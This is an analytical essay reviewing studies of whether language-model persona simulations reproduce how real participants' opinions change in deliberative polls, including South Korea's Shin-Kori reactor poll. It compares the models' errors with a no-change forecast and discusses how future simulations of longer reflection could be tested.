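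The "five to seven times" figure is too high because one of the five statements favors the other side. The table shows how agreement with each statement changed.

| Statement about "those people" | Participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They just don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
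| They have good reasons, but there are better ones on the other side | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

Participants came to agree more that the other side had good reasons, which suggests less hostility, but the published average counts this change as more hostility. If we reverse the scoring of that statement, hostility fell by 0.62 points among people and by 1.31 among Gemini's personas, about twice as much, so the finding that Gemini wildly exaggerated people's movement no longer holds. GPT-5.1's personas still moved the wrong way, with hostility rising by 0.53.

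The models only read a briefing, while the people in Dallas spent a long weekend talking with supporters of the other party and questioning experts. That contact may well be why people became less hostile, in which case a model that has only read a briefing should soften less. DeepSeek's lack of movement could therefore be realistic, since the half-hour video in Tanzania had no detectable effect on opinions either. But 97 percent of DeepSeek's answers to these statements did not change, compared with about a quarter of the participants' answers, and people who merely take a survey twice change far more than 3 percent of their answers. The lack of discussion also doesn't explain why Gemini softened more than people did.

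Wali and Tayyab ran a control in which the briefing was a Wikipedia article on an irrelevant subject, such as the history of pasta or the rules of chess. The personas of GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile to Republicans after reading it. Such articles give no reason to think better of Republicans, so this looks like an artifact of putting a long text before the question. A little over half of Gemini's softening would therefore have happened with any text. For GPT-5.1, the artifact hid part of the policy briefing's effect, which was to make its personas 1.25 points more hostile than the irrelevant articles did.

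The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers replaced "those people" with the name of the other party and left out independents, Gemini's average softening fell from 1.36 points to 0.34.

Wali and Tayyab's explanation is that the models fall back on a stereotype of the persona, such as a partisan who despises the other side, instead of inferring how that person would respond to the briefing. They call this "self-sycophancy." They acknowledge that the models' answers can't show what process produced them. The pasta result also suggests that some of the movement was unrelated to partisanship.

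GPT-5.1 did better on the 47 policy questions, where its average moved opposite to the participants' on only 12. But its individual personas changed too little. Ninety-two percent of their policy answers moved by less than two points, compared with 52 percent of the participants' answers. Some of this difference is noise, since people answer differently when retested, while the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time.

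### Debates and monologues

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether persona agents respond to one another, as people are supposed to in a deliberative poll. They first gave 640 Korean personas eight two-option policy questions from national surveys. Their main model was GPT-6-sol, and they repeated the tests with five other models.

The personas matched the Korean public poorly even before any discussion. GPT-6-sol's figures were off by 31 percentage points on average. All of its personas put flexible work for parents ahead of more generous parental leave pay, while only 61 percent of real respondents did. When real demographic groups differed, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than guessing. They also varied too little within groups. In a version with more options, two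 personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices nearly half the time, compared with less than 8 percent of the time for two real people who matched in the same ways.

Jang and colleagues then put the agents into groups of six, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once. The researchers privately asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round. With GPT-6-sol, nearly half the agents changed sides, and most groups went from an even split to a clear majority. The agents gave reasons, responded to earlier points and produced more distinct arguments as the debate went on.

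For comparison, the researchers ran "sealed monologues," in which the same agents spoke three times but saw only their own earlier statements. Overall, opinions after the monologues were close to those after the debates in five of the six models. With GPT-6-sol, the average number of agents on a given side differed by no more than a quarter of an agent between the two formats on six of the seven questions. The debates had some effect on individual groups, mostly on the question that divided the personas most evenly.

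Australian jurors in Goodin and Niemeyer's study changed their opinions more while taking in information than while talking, so a change without discussion isn't suspicious in itself. But the simulated agents in a monologue took in no information either. They reread what they had just said, and about four in ten changed sides. People don't seem to do this, since British citizens who wrote out their reasons in Blumenau's experiment were no less stable in their opinions than those who didn't.

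On most questions, groups that began unanimously on one side tended to finish close to groups that began unanimously on the other. Their final positions usually differed from the Korean public's, but were on the side that most of the personas had chosen at the start. This suggests that the model has its own leaning, and that agents drift toward it the longer they talk. Simple mean reversion can't explain the drift, because repeating the survey without speeches left the groups nearly even.

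Simulated citizens changed sides far less often when a line in their instructions reminded them of their original positions at the start of the debate. Almost none of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides after the reminder. In the other models, between 1 and 15 percent did when reminded of a position they had chosen themselves, compared with 40 to 49 percent without the reminder. A simulation used to forecast opinion change could therefore show a lot of it or hardly any, depending on a design choice that has nothing to do with the issue being debated.

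The transcript of a simulated deliberation is a poor guide to whether the agents are listening to each other, though Leike saw it as an advantage that anyone could read one and judge whether it represented their views well. Jang and colleagues had two other language models grade debates on how well speakers justified their points, respected others and responded to them. Debates in which no agent changed its position scored at least as high on all three as debates in which many did.

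### The Shin-Kori reactors

South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, allows a comparison with real deliberators. Among participants who took a side, 57.0 percent favored resuming construction in the first survey, 59.3 percent after receiving study materials and presentations, and 59.2 percent after the three-day session.

Those percentages don't show the fall in undecided participants, from 35.8 percent of the panel in the first survey to 3.3 percent by the end. Support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. Participants who formed opinions split between the two sides in roughly the same proportions as those who already had one.

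Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel in age, sex and initial opinions. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents took the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, took it again, and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those taking a side who favored resuming construction.

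| | First survey | After information | After discussion | Error in the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 16.2 |

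All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel decided. A forecast of no change from deliberation, 57.0 percent, would have been off by 2.2 points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the simulated debates.

That comparison is a little unfair to the simulations, because the forecaster knows how the panel answered the first survey and the agents don't. Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent its respondent's first answer, if the respondent had one. The errors shrank to between 5 and 16 points, but mostly because agents took the side they had been given. No model was as accurate as assuming no change.

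Another fair test is to compare only how far each simulation moved, regardless of where it started. The panel moved 2.2 points toward resuming. GPT-4.1-mini moved 5.9 points in the same direction and DeepSeek 1.9, while the other four moved toward halting, Qwen by 46 points. DeepSeek's change was almost exactly right, although its final figure was the worst. Adding its change to the panel's first answer would give a better forecast than assuming no change. But this may well be luck, because DeepSeek is one model out of six on a single question, and its agents moved up five points and then back down three to get there.

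The no-change forecast won't always do this well. It would have been off by 31 points on Republican support for cutting the number of refugees in Dallas. A fair test would cover many questions, including some on which opinion moved a lot, and compare average errors:

skill = 1 − (average error of the simulation ÷ average error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect simulation has a skill score of 1, and one no more accurate than a forecast of no change scores 0. On Shin-Kori, the best model scores −3.6. People did change their views on Wali and Tayyab's five statements about the other party, but the no-change forecast is still closer, with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.15 for GPT-5.1 and 1.34 for Gemini. Both models therefore have negative skill there too.

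The agents got some things right. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models correctly identified which group was more favorable to the reactors in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Party was one of the attributes, which may be why they did better here than on the national surveys. When Jang and colleagues offered an undecided option, the share of agents choosing it fell during the process in every model, as it did in the panel.

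When the researchers asked without assigning a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, yet their simulations still failed on this question. Renaming the reactors to disguise the case brought no model more than two points closer to the panel, so recall of the real result does not explain the failure.

Simulated discussion didn't help either. In four of the six models, the sealed monologues came closer to the panel's final figure than the debates did. Jang and colleagues also showed agents a statement against their position and varied only its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the statement appeared as their own previous remark, 75 percent when it had no source, 34 percent when it came from an expert and 18 percent when it came from another participant. If deliberation works by people learning from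 fellow citizens, these agents simulate it poorly, because other participants persuaded them least.

The simulated event lacked the real one's expert presentations, question sessions, moderators and three days of discussion. But the real panel's figures barely changed over those three days, so the absence of these elements can't easily explain why the simulated figures changed so much.

### Could better simulations do better?

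Defenders of simulated deliberation can point out that these tests left out much of what Leike proposed. He wanted each agent to have a one- or two-page account of a real person's upbringing, moral convictions and formative experiences, because people with the same demographic profile often disagree. The Shin-Kori agents had five facts each. In Jang and colleagues' national survey test, adding a written life story to the demographic profile didn't reduce the average error, which was 31 points with the story and 30 without it. But those stories described invented people, so they couldn't include what makes a real person disagree with others who share her demographic profile.

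Another experiment used richer profiles of real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched 391 people with agents that had their demographics, personality test answers, familiarity with the topic and initial opinion. Each person read three messages from others about a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs or penalty shootouts in football, and on average moved slightly toward a more balanced position. The agents did not reproduce these changes well. Even these profiles did not include people's reasons for their opinions. Organizers of the next deliberative poll could test Leike's version by collecting life histories from participants before they read the briefing.

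The researchers also switched off reasoning, which lets many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Wali and Tayyab did ask Gemini to reason step by step, and its personas then always moved in the same direction as people on the five statements. But by the published average, they still softened 5.7 times as much as people did. Wali and Tayyab ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and a newer model that reasons at length might do better. It might also do worse, because a model that weighs every argument carefully may poorly imitate a participant who is tired by Sunday afternoon, even if it better predicts what she would think on reflection.

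The answer format might also matter. Wali and Tayyab's models could reply only with a number, and Jang and colleagues' agents had to choose between two positions. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulations should let models answer in free text, because fixed options hide unusual views and the reasoning behind an answer. Free text would help researchers see whether a persona changed its mind for a reason that its real counterpart might have. Researchers would still need numerical answers to compare with those of the real participants, who answered on the same scales.

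Probably the most important omission is training on human deliberation, which was Leike's central idea. Both studies used ordinary commercial or open models playing a role. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *DEBATE*. They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of four to discuss one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person privately rated the statement from 1 to 6 and gave a reason, wrote short posts, chatted for four minutes with each of the other three, and rated it again. The final data cover 2,788 people in 697 groups. The researchers then gave each person a simulated twin with the same profile, first rating, reason and opening post.

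Without extra training, the twins came to agree with one another much more than the real groups did. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on what real people had written. This reduced the excess agreement, even on statements not in the training data, which matters because Leike wants to simulate deliberation on new questions. But the twins' opinions still changed differently from real people's.

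This is the best support so far for Leike's plan, but it is limited. Matching how much a group converges is easier than matching who moves and why. The human discussions also lasted less than half an hour and had no briefing or experts, so the models learned from online chat rather than the kind of deliberation that happens in a deliberative poll. Better records exist, since Goyal and colleagues have already matched transcripts from an online deliberation to participants' opinions before and after it. A larger model trained on many such events might do much better than those Jang and colleagues tested.

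Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments instead of forecasting opinions. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end of the debate, and about three-quarters eventually gave reasons for both sides. Organizers could use these reasons to check whether their briefing has missed anything. Nobody has yet tested whether the arguments match those real citizens would raise, but an argument's usefulness doesn't depend on who or what thought of it, so a mistake here would do less harm than a wrong forecast.

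### From past polls to longer reflection

Suppose somebody builds a simulation that predicts deliberative polls well, then runs it for the equivalent of ten years to find out what people would think on reflection. Its success with past polls would be necessary for trusting the result, but not sufficient.

Real participants get tired, forget things and run out of time, so a simulation of ideal deliberators should disagree with them. Developers can still test the simulation against a real poll by running it under ordinary conditions, with two days, the same briefing and a human capacity to forget. If it matches the poll under those conditions and reaches a different conclusion with more time, the extra time may be the reason. If it doesn't match the poll, nobody can tell whether a different conclusion comes from better reflection or from a bad model. A simulation that failed this test could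 still be right about people's reflective views, but we would have no reason to think so.

The test isn't sufficient because very different simulations can pass it. The rule that predicts no change came within 2.2 points on Shin-Kori, though it contains no information about deliberation. A model could also do well by memorizing published results, though that didn't happen here. It could also have learned the organizers' habits along with the participants' reasoning. If briefings tend to favor one side, a perfect imitation of past polls will favor it too, and running the simulation for longer could increase the bias.

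Even a simulation that correctly predicts the results of the first weekend, and for good reasons, may go wrong later. In the earlier city example, support for free buses falls from 60 to 40 percent when residents learn the cost, then rises to 75 percent when they learn how much traffic the scheme would remove. Two simulations could both predict the fall to 40 percent, but one might then predict 75 percent and the other 30. Both would match the results of a poll that covered only the cost.

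Researchers could narrow this gap by testing simulations on longer deliberations than the ones used to train them. They could train a model on records from the first few weekends of many citizens' assemblies, publish its predictions of the members' private opinions at the end, and compare these with the no-change forecast. Assemblies would have to survey their members privately along the way, as deliberative polls do. If the predictions stayed accurate from the third weekend to the tenth, it would be reasonable to trust them for an eleventh, but much less reasonable to trust them about what members would want if they were wiser or kinder, because no assembly has produced records of that.
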